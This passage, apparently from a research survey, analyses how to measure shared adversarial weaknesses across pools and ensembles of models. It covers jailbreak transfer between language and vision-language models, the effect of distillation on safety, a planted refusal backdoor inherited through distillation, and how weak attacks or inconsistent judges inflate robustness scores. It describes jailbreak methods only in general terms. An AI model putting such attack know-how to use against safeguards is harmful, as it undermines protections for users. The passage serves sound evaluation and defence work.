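With a perfect joint attack and six models, the factor in brackets is 2.8, so if two attacks are enough, the search might use up to five. But a search that breaks at least one new model at each step never needs more than six attacks, so the guarantee is nearly useless for such a small pool. It is more useful for 1,000 models, where the search would need at most 15 attacks if two were enough. Even then, we would have to know *α*, which nobody can observe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present the theorem as a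 guide to when the search works well, rather than as a certificate.

### A weak attack makes the pool look safer

A weak joint attack can cause a much larger error than greedy choices do. Suppose a single input would break all six models, but the search finds only inputs that break one model each. The estimate is then 1 instead of 0.17. If the search finds nothing, the estimate is also 1.

Nobody can put a general limit on this error, because an efficient attack with any guaranteed *α* could determine whether a given network has any adversarial input, which is an NP-hard problem.

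Both errors raise the estimate. A low SAR is therefore good evidence that the models share weaknesses, because the researchers have the attacks that prove it, as long as they correctly judged which attacks succeeded. A high SAR may only mean that they searched poorly for attacks.

The search for image classifiers has a weakness of this kind because its joint attack maximises the average loss of the remaining models, which it can raise by making an already fooled model more wrong instead of fooling another one. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that attacks on an average loss made randomised ensembles look much too robust. The problem is probably worse in varied pools, where different changes to the image raise different models' losses, so it could exaggerate the difference in SAR between varied and uniform pools.

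We also can't replace the joint attack with a table of transfer rates. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 models that read both text and images, and built images that make such models answer harmful requests. An image built on one model almost never worked on another. Judging by transfer rates alone, an attacker would need about one image per model.

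However, when they optimised a single image against eight models at once, it broke all eight. They got the same result with each of three different groups of eight. For such a group, SAR is 1/8, the lowest possible value, even though transfer between members is close to zero. The joint attack took about as many optimisation steps as an attack on one model.

None of these images broke any model outside its group of eight, so a low SAR doesn't imply that attacks will work on models the attacker has no access to. The near-zero transfer rates also depended on the attacks available at the time. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since used a single model to build images that transfer to others.

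### Pools of students

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested SAR on three pools of 20 classifiers trained on MNIST digits. The models in the least diverse pool differ only in their random starting points. Those in the second pool also differ in training data and regularisation, and those in the third differ in network design as well. They found that models with similar individual robustness can form pools with very different SAR.

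They then looked at distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. On MNIST, training several students on one teacher could lower the pool's SAR while each student's robustness stayed about the same.

Distillation is common among language models, where developers often train small models on the answers of a stronger one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used three pools:

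- a small pool of ten models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters
- a medium pool of six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama
- a large pool of eight models from five developers

All three pools were trained on reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, and the medium and large pools were then trained further on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The main attack adds a short text to a harmful request, and an automatic judge labels each model's answer as harmful or not.

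The table shows the mean number of attacks per request for the medium and large pools, over 100 requests:

| Pool and share to break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, all 6 models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Medium, 4 models | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Medium, 3 models | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Large, all 8 models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Large, 6 models | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
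| Large, 4 models | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

SAR fell at every stage. Training on DeepSeek-R1 reduced the number of attacks needed to break every model by 6% in the medium pool and 25% in the large one. Training on Opus 4.6 then reduced it by a further 44% in the medium pool but only 6% in the large one. We can't tell which teacher does more harm, because the Opus training always came second.

The medium pool's 6% fall is only about 19 attacks over 100 requests. Four requests could account for it if the pool at first resisted them, so that each counted as six attacks, and a single attack later succeeded on each. The large pool's 6% fall after the Opus training, about 25 attacks, could depend on about as few requests. The 25% and 44% falls are much too large to come from so few requests.

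Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with three other attacks. One uses the same search with different starting texts, another uses a different search, and the third rewrites the whole request in ordinary language. The rewriting attack is a useful check because it ranks attempts first by how many models they break, which avoids the problem with average losses. Its results are harder to compare, though, because they cover 25 requests for the original models and 22 for the students, selected separately.

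All the results in the table come from models with reasoning mode switched off. The student models learned from reasoning, and many people would use them with reasoning mode on. Turning it on could change how often the models fail and how much their failures overlap.

### SAR compared with individual robustness

For the small pool, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tracked both measures during training on DeepSeek-R1. The SAR for breaking 85% of the pool (nine of the ten models) fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that a typical model resists, fell by 5.3%. SAR also dropped sooner, after 5% of one pass through the training data, while individual robustness first dropped clearly after 15%. They conclude that SAR is a more sensitive indicator of risk to the pool.

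But a larger percentage fall in SAR than in individual robustness doesn't show that the models now share more weaknesses. Suppose that ten models fail independently and each resists any given attack 70% of the time. An attacker who tries attacks one after another needs about 5.9 on average to break nine of the ten. If each model's resistance falls by 5%, to 66.5%, the attacker needs about 5.2, or 12% fewer. That is more than twice the percentage fall in individual robustness, although the models still fail independently.

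The 12% shows that much of a 15% fall could come from individually weaker models, though it isn't a prediction for the experiment because this attacker is less efficient than the greedy search. To find out how much of the fall comes from weaker models, we would need to compare the measured SAR with the value expected from models with the same success rates but unrelated failures, as Toups and colleagues did for joint failures.

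### Two ways to score 1

Very different pools can get the same score. For six models and an attacker who wants to break them all:

| Pool | Models that someone can break | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can break any model | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| Each model needs its own attack | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| One attack breaks five models, nothing breaks the sixth | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| One attack breaks all the models | 6 of 6 | 0.17 |

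The first pool is ideal and the second is fragile throughout, so SAR has to be read alongside individual robustness. The curve helps with the third pool, whose SAR drops to 0.17 if the attacker needs to break only five models. Full coverage alone doesn't distinguish the first pool, which is unbreakable, from an extremely fragile one in which every model needs its own attack. At half coverage, the unbreakable pool still scores 1, while the fragile one scores 0.5.

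The rule for unbreakable pools also affects the averages in the experiments. The average of 5.408 attacks for the original large pool counts each request on which the search failed to break all eight models as eight attacks. Suppose this happened on half the requests and the others took 2.8 attacks on average. The mean would be 5.4. If training then cut the share of unbroken requests to 25%, and the rest still took 2.8 attacks on average, the mean would be 4.1. This would reproduce the whole effect of the DeepSeek-R1 training without any change in the number of attacks needed for a breakable request.

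Those shares are invented, but the real ones would be easy to report. A table could list the share of requests on which the search succeeded next to the mean number of attacks for those requests.

Models that fail without an attack cause a similar problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count a model as already broken if it gives a harmful answer to the plain request, which is sensible because no attack should get credit for that failure. But with list 2 from the earlier example, if C and D started answering the plain request, the attacker would need only attacks 3 and 4 to break the rest of the pool. SAR would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, even though no attack would work on more models than before.

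Training can easily have this effect, since even harmless training data can make a model refuse less. Counting plain-request failures separately before and after training would show how much of the fall in SAR is due to them.

### A shared teacher or simply more training?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare each pool before and after training on a shared teacher. They don't include a pool given the same amount of further training without a shared teacher. The fall in SAR could therefore come from the shared teacher, the shared training questions, or further training of any kind.

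Another complication is that the medium pool's six original models are base models, which haven't had safety training. They may have learned to refuse some requests from DeepSeek-R1's answers, as well as picking up shared weaknesses, and these two effects would push SAR in opposite directions. That might be why the first stage changed so little in this pool.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, provide part of the missing comparison. They trained three small models on ordinary, harmless instructions, once with human-written answers alone and once with a larger model as a teacher as well. They then tested the models on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set:

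| Attack success rate | Before training | Trained without a teacher | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Further training weakened all three models even without a teacher. Adding a teacher weakened Llama and Gemma considerably more but made no real difference to Qwen. So at least some of the fall in SAR probably isn't caused by a teacher, particularly in a pool made up mostly of Qwen models.

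These results also depended on training in the usual chat format, with special markers around each message. When Budathoki and colleagues kept the markers for the student but removed them from the teacher's input, Llama's rate after distillation was 13.4% instead of 39.8%. Their experiment doesn't answer the main question about pools, because each student learned from a teacher in its own family and they measured each model separately.

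Even training on safe answers can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after learning from a teacher's responses to harmful requests. The paper suggests that distillation can amplify a teacher's occasional failures, but it also notes that harmless training data alone can reduce safety. Both are also possible explanations for the results of the SAR experiments.

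*Inherited or Learned?* by Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) uses a better design to study backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants during training. Here, a rare string of letters makes the teacher refuse an ordinary request. The researchers trained students on 3,000 of the teacher's answers, including 150 to requests with the trigger. They also trained students on the same requests without a teacher, using human-written answers to the normal requests and the planted refusal for the other 150.

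They scored each student by how much more often it refused after the real trigger than after similar strings. When the trigger came at the end of the request, the average scores were:

| Student | With the teacher | Without the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The second column shows that only Qwen needed the teacher to learn the backdoor, since Llama and Gemma learned it almost as well from the 150 examples alone. The same control would work for SAR, although SAR measures other kinds of weakness. Researchers could train three copies of a pool of models on the same questions, one with a single teacher, one with a different teacher for each model, and one with human-written answers. If SAR fell further in the first copy than in the second, at similar levels of individual robustness, the shared teacher would be the likely cause.

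There is some evidence that a teacher passes on specific weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained three student models on harmless answers from a teacher in a different family. They mixed in each student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred better to its teacher. Weaker safeguards in the student can't easily explain this, because the teacher hadn't changed.

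Two students of the same teacher might then also become more alike, though Angell and colleagues tested transfer only from student to teacher. The effect may be limited when the students start from different base models. Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks work on a model depends mostly on its pretraining run, and distillation doesn't replace a student's original pretraining.

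## Using the measures to compare defences

An operator choosing between two groups of models might prefer the group whose members differ more, but this can be the less safe choice. Take two randomised ensembles, each of which picks one of two members with equal probability, and an attacker who builds every attack on one member:

| | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the member it was built on | 50% | 100% |
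| Share of those successes that transfer | 80% | 30% |
| Attack fools the other member | 40% | 30% |
| Ensemble fails | 45% | 65% |

(This assumes that an attack that fails on its source member also fails on the other.)

If *s* is the success rate on the source member and *t* is the transfer rate, the ensemble fails *s(1 + t)/2* of the time. The second ensemble would fail 50% of the time even if no attack transferred, so making its members more different would not make it as safe as the first.

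A joint attack could also do more damage to the second ensemble. If the table shows the best possible attack on each member, a joint attack could raise the first ensemble's failure rate to 50% at most, but the second's to 100%. Any measure of difference should therefore appear beside each member's robustness.

### Smoother members and the LOTOS method

Training can improve one of these quantities while worsening the other. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) limited how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the output by more than *Ld*. The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on the constant of the whole network, so the researchers capped each layer's constant.

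Training ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks with progressively lower caps made each network more robust on its own, but attacks transferred more often between the networks.

This seems to contradict *TRS*, which found that smoothness limits transfer, but the two papers use different denominators. *TRS* counts the inputs on which an attack fools both models as a share of all inputs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count them as a share of the inputs that both models get right beforehand and on which the attack fools its source. They chose this rate because the other one also depends on the models' accuracy and on the strength of the attack. (*TRS* also defines smoothness differently, by how quickly the gradient changes.)

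The second rate isn't independent of robustness either. Suppose that smoothing two models, A and B, has this effect on attacks built on A:

| Out of 100 images | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools A | 100 | 30 |
| Attack fools both A and B | 40 | 18 |
| Transfer rate, as a share of all images | 40% | 18% |
| Transfer rate, as a share of successes on A | 40% | 60% |

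The models look more alike in the last row, but this may be because the attacks that still succeed are on the easiest images, as with any weak attack. A model picked at random from the two would now fail on 24% of images instead of 70%. Some of the extra transfer in the LOTOS experiment could come from the same selection of easy images.

The theoretical argument in *LOTOS* has a similar gap. An attack of length *ε* can change a model's loss by at most *Lε*, so the difference between two models' average losses grows by at most *2Lε* under attack. A small *L* therefore makes the models behave alike under attack, but this may be because the attack fails on both. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues present the result only as a possible sign of more transfer.

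LOTOS keeps the networks smooth but makes them sensitive to different changes. Each layer amplifies some directions of its input more than others, and a perturbation along the most amplified ones does the most damage. During training, LOTOS takes the directions that a layer in one network amplifies most and passes them through the corresponding layer of another network. If the output is longer than a set length, the training loss goes up. LOTOS repeats this for every pair of networks, with each network taking both roles. For convolutional layers, a few directions are enough, so the method adds little computation.

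LOTOS raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points under black-box attacks. Adding it to earlier methods of training robust ensembles raised the robust accuracy of those methods by 10.7 points. These gains are better evidence of robustness than a lower transfer rate because robust accuracy is measured on the whole ensemble. The 6-point gain may not hold against an attacker with copies of all the networks, who could look for a direction to which every network is moderately sensitive.

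Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's later thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), says that smoothness both helps and harms ensembles. Elsewhere, the thesis uses the extra transfer in a method for removing the influence of chosen training data from a model.

### Weak attacks inflate the scores

A comparison also depends on how good the attacks are. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence makes an ensemble out of a single image classifier. It gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and takes a separate prediction from each of several layers. The CrossMax rule then combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, and using the third-highest rescaled score for each class.

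The defence did well against AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then designed attacks specifically for it, with the same limit of 8 steps out of 255 per colour value:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
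| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary many-step attack | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack built on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of two tuned attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the sampling error is about 5 points at most, far too small to explain the drops.

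Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The noise and CrossMax made the loss jump up and down over tiny distances, so the gradient rarely pointed towards an adversarial input. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and tried the resulting images on the real defence. A direct attack should normally do better than a transferred one, so it is a strong sign of masking when the transferred attack does better.

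Another check tests the attack on a problem with a known answer. The tester retrains the classifier's last layer so that every image has an adversarial input nearby, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. In one such test, the attack found an adversarial input only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Evaluations of defences can contain errors. A bug in the first version of this evaluation allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The researchers now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

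Running an attack for longer can also change how two defences compare. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) tested an ordinary ensemble of two networks and a pair they had adversarially trained together. Under a 20-step attack, the ordinary pair was 38% accurate and the adversarially trained pair was 52% accurate. Under a 500-step attack, the ordinary pair's accuracy fell to 2%, while the other pair's stayed at 52%.

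The same problem affects language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers often test such defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They warn that their own rates aren't comparable between defences because the tests differed, so the results undermine the original scores but don't provide a new ranking.

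### What the comparisons held fixed

Even with a good attack, a comparison can give diversity the credit for an improvement that has another cause. An early example is Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, who combined many classifiers, each trained on images altered in a particular way, such as by rotation or compression. They measured diversity as

*diversity = number of inputs the weakest member gets right − number that all members get right*

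If the weakest member is right on 70 images and all members are right on 50, the score is 20. The score is 0 both when every member is right on every image and when the members are identical weak models.

Meng and colleagues drew random groups of 2 to 14 classifiers from a library of 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Larger groups tended to be more diverse and to make fewer errors under attack. Under one attack, the worst group's error rate fell from 50% to 26%. However, adding a member can't increase the number of images that all members get right, so the diversity score tends to rise with group size. Averaging more outputs could also reduce errors by itself, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from diversity.

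In another test, Meng and colleagues compared mixed groups with groups of the same size that used only rotations or only shifts. The mixed groups did best in most cases. This test controls for size but not for the robustness of the individual members, and some alterations block attacks much better than others. Meng and colleagues caution that their study of diversity covers only one metric and one library of alterations.

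The attacks in these tests targeted an undefended classifier. When an attacker knew every member and could distort the images heavily, 72% of the attacked images defeated a majority vote, fooling 18 of the 22 members on average. Each attacked image took 34 seconds to build, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model.

Grefenstette and colleagues controlled for the size of the system by comparing a pair of networks with one wider network that has about as many parameters as the pair. All four systems below had adversarial training, and the accuracies are for a 500-step attack on CIFAR-10:

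| System | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 44% |
| One network with about twice as many parameters | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately and then averaged | 47% |
| Two networks, trained together against joint attacks | 52% |

The last pair beat the single network by 8 points but the wider network by only 5. Averaging two separately trained networks was no better than making one network wider.

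Grefenstette and colleagues also tested each member of a four-network ensemble separately. Under the strongest attacks, the members were 24% to 44% accurate and the ensemble was about 49% accurate, so the members' individual accuracies would underestimate the ensemble's robustness. The researchers suggest that each member may be more confident on the images it can defend, and so have more influence on the ensemble's average for those images.

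#### AdROD

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of diversity. Its defence is meant to help car cameras detect objects such as stop signs, even if someone has stuck a patch on the sign to hide it from the software. A generator turns random numbers into ten new detectors for each video frame. In the main comparison, the system keeps every object that at least one detector finds.

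The first source of diversity is a training penalty on similar weights. The second, which they call functional diversity, gives each detector its own way of shuffling the pixels within small blocks of the image. The detectors learn to recognise objects in these shuffled images. Accuracy in the table is mean average precision, a standard score for object detection:

| Diversity | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack |
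|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.5% | 56.2% |
| Weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Function only | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

Averaged over several strengths of the weight penalty, adding functional diversity to weight diversity cut the attack success rate by 26.3 points and accuracy without an attack by 10.5 points. Weight distance was an imperfect guide in *MorphStrata*'s forecasting tests too.

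The comparisons in the table use the same base detector, combining rule and attack, and the attack was built on the undefended detector. But shuffling the pixels also scrambles the patch, so each detector may have become harder to fool on its own.

The combining rule would magnify such an improvement, since the system misses a sign only if all ten detectors miss it. If the detectors failed independently, lowering each one's miss rate on attacked signs from 95% to 85% would lower the system's from about 60% to about 20%. Real detectors don't fail independently, but a modest improvement in each one could still explain much of the difference. Success rates for single detectors would help settle this.

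Wu and colleagues also tried attackers who knew everything about the system except the random numbers in use, and the success rate rose only to 25.7%. However, patches built against ten generated detectors did worse than patches built against two. They also fooled the undefended detector, which was one of their targets, only 22–33% of the time, compared with 73% for the original attack. The search for a good patch may have failed, so a better attack might do more damage.

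The final version of AdROD treats disagreement between the detectors as a sign of an attack. This brings accuracy without an attack back up to 54.1%, but the system takes 13 times as long as a single detector. A second version starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In an outdoor test, this version took about five times as long as a single detector on average during attacks, and 5.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 2.5% for the version that always runs the extra detectors.

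#### CEAR

Evaluators can avoid depending on the quality of an attack by proving that no attack can succeed. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a system classifies correctly and for which no change up to a given length can alter the answer.

They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p*, with *p* above one half, it remains the most common one for any change shorter than

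*radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If *σ* is 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for *p* = 90% and 1.16 for *p* = 99%. The system estimates *p* by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability but not certainty.

CEAR treats an ensemble of five networks as a single classifier and applies the same formula. To make the networks more diverse, Sadig and colleagues trained them with different amounts of noise. They also tried two ways of combining the outputs: an average that gives more weight to the more robust networks, and a geometric median, which limits the influence of unusual outputs. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

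| System | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25) | Certified accuracy at radius 1 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 37% | 11% |
| SWEEN, an earlier ensemble | 46% | 16% |
| CEAR, weighted average, same noise | 47% | 15% |
| CEAR, weighted average, varied noise | 49% | 20% |
| CEAR, median, same noise | 51% | 16% |
| CEAR, median, varied noise | 45% | 18% |

To isolate the effect of the varied noise, we have to compare rows with the same combining rule. At the smaller radius, the varied noise added 2 points with the weighted average but subtracted 6 with the median. At the larger radius, it helped with both rules. The value of this kind of diversity therefore depends on how the system combines its members and how large a change the attacker can make.

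Sadig and colleagues also measured transfer by attacking one member at a time and testing the attacks across the ensemble. With changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate was 46% for CEAR with the weighted average and 60.1% for SWEEN. The single network's rate of 96.6% isn't a fair comparison because it comes from attacking that network directly.

The certificate guarantees little against these attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 0.03 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.66. CEAR's best certified accuracy was 15% at radius 1.5 and 10% at radius 1.75. Its true robust accuracy against such changes could be much higher, and a joint attack on the whole ensemble would help narrow the range. The ensemble also took about five times as long as the single network.

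#### Testing several methods with the same attacks

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, ran the same attacks on several earlier ensemble methods and their own method, CEAT. All the ensembles had adversarial training. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | No attack | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
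| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| CEAT, favouring ordinary accuracy | 89.1% | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| CEAT, favouring robustness | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

ADP and TRS are almost level under the 20-step attack, but TRS is 3 points ahead under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues used different optimisers and numbers of training rounds for different methods, so some of the gaps may come from those choices.

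The DVERGE results show how much the members' robustness matters. With adversarial training, DVERGE reached 44.3% against changes of up to about 0.03, but it reached only 10.5% in the *TRS* tests, which allowed smaller changes.

### Judges, attempts and prompts for language models

It is usually easy to tell whether an image classifier gave the wrong label. For a language model, someone has to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and compared three automatic judges. The first counts any answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second is a trained classifier, and the third is a language model that considers whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. For three of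 the attacks, the average success rates were:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The first attack ranks highest of the eight with two of the judges and lowest with the third. On one model, 31 of 50 answers selected for review only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps the attacker. We can't correct for the disagreement between judges by treating one as stricter than another, because the classifier and the language model each count some answers as successful attacks that the other does not.

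A judge's mistakes can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts, with no prompts in common. If the judge wrongly counts both models' answers to another 20 prompts as harmful, their Jaccard overlap rises from 0 to 0.5.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

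*1 − (1 − p)^K*

If attempts are independent, two models with attack success rates of 1% and 5% per attempt have success rates of 63% and 99% after 100 attempts. With enough attempts, both models would fail on every prompt and their overlap would be 1, even if they had nothing else in common.

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the ranking of two attacks reversed when the number of answers each could collect per request changed. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers for each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with only one. When both could collect at most five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack's starting points were also cut from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

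Success rates also depend on the choice of prompts, since models answer some harmful requests without any attack. According to the language-model judge, Vicuna answered 24% of the unmodified requests, while the other two models answered none. A set with more requests that Vicuna answers without an attack would make attacks on it look more effective.

If an attack gets many attempts, the baseline needs more than one answer to each unmodified request. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without changing it, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand suggested about 42%. An attack that succeeds on 50% of requests after 100 attempts may therefore be no better than repeating the unmodified request.

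The experiment used only 50 requests and wasn't repeated in full, so small differences between success rates mean little. For a single model, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. The largest differences between judges are far too big for this error to explain.

### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison should give each member's robustness and a matrix of transfer rates between members, covering both directions for every pair. It should also state the denominator of each rate. The simplest way is to publish the counts: how many inputs both models got right before the attack, and on how many of those the attack fooled the source, the target and both. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need. For language models, the matrix should include reruns on the source model and use a judge that people have checked on a sample of answers.

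The main result should come from a joint adaptive attack on the whole system, including its combining rule and any randomness. Success rates on individual members can't replace this. The attack must try to maximise the system's actual failure rate, as Dbouk and Shanbhag showed when they broke a randomised ensemble. Researchers can check whether the attack is strong enough by giving it more steps and by trying it on a modified system with known adversarial inputs.

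Each defence should face the same attack budget. The same number of steps doesn't always take the same amount of computing, because a step against five models takes about five times as much as a step against one. For language models, the budget should include calls to any other models that help write the attack prompts. Attack success rates at several budgets are more useful than a single figure, especially if the ranking of the defences changes with the budget.

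A comparison of defences should include accuracy without an attack as well as robust accuracy, since developers can often trade one for the other. Li and colleagues changed two of CEAT's settings, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 5 points and lowered its accuracy without an attack by 3.4 points. The comparison should also include the compute needed to train and run each system, and a single model that needs a similar amount. Without that model, we can't tell whether an ensemble of five is better than one network five times the size.

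Researchers should train each system several times with different random seeds and report how much the results vary. Suppose one defence scores 2 points higher than another on average, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs. If we train each defence once, the worse one will score higher about 24% of the time. If we average five runs of each, this falls to about 6%.
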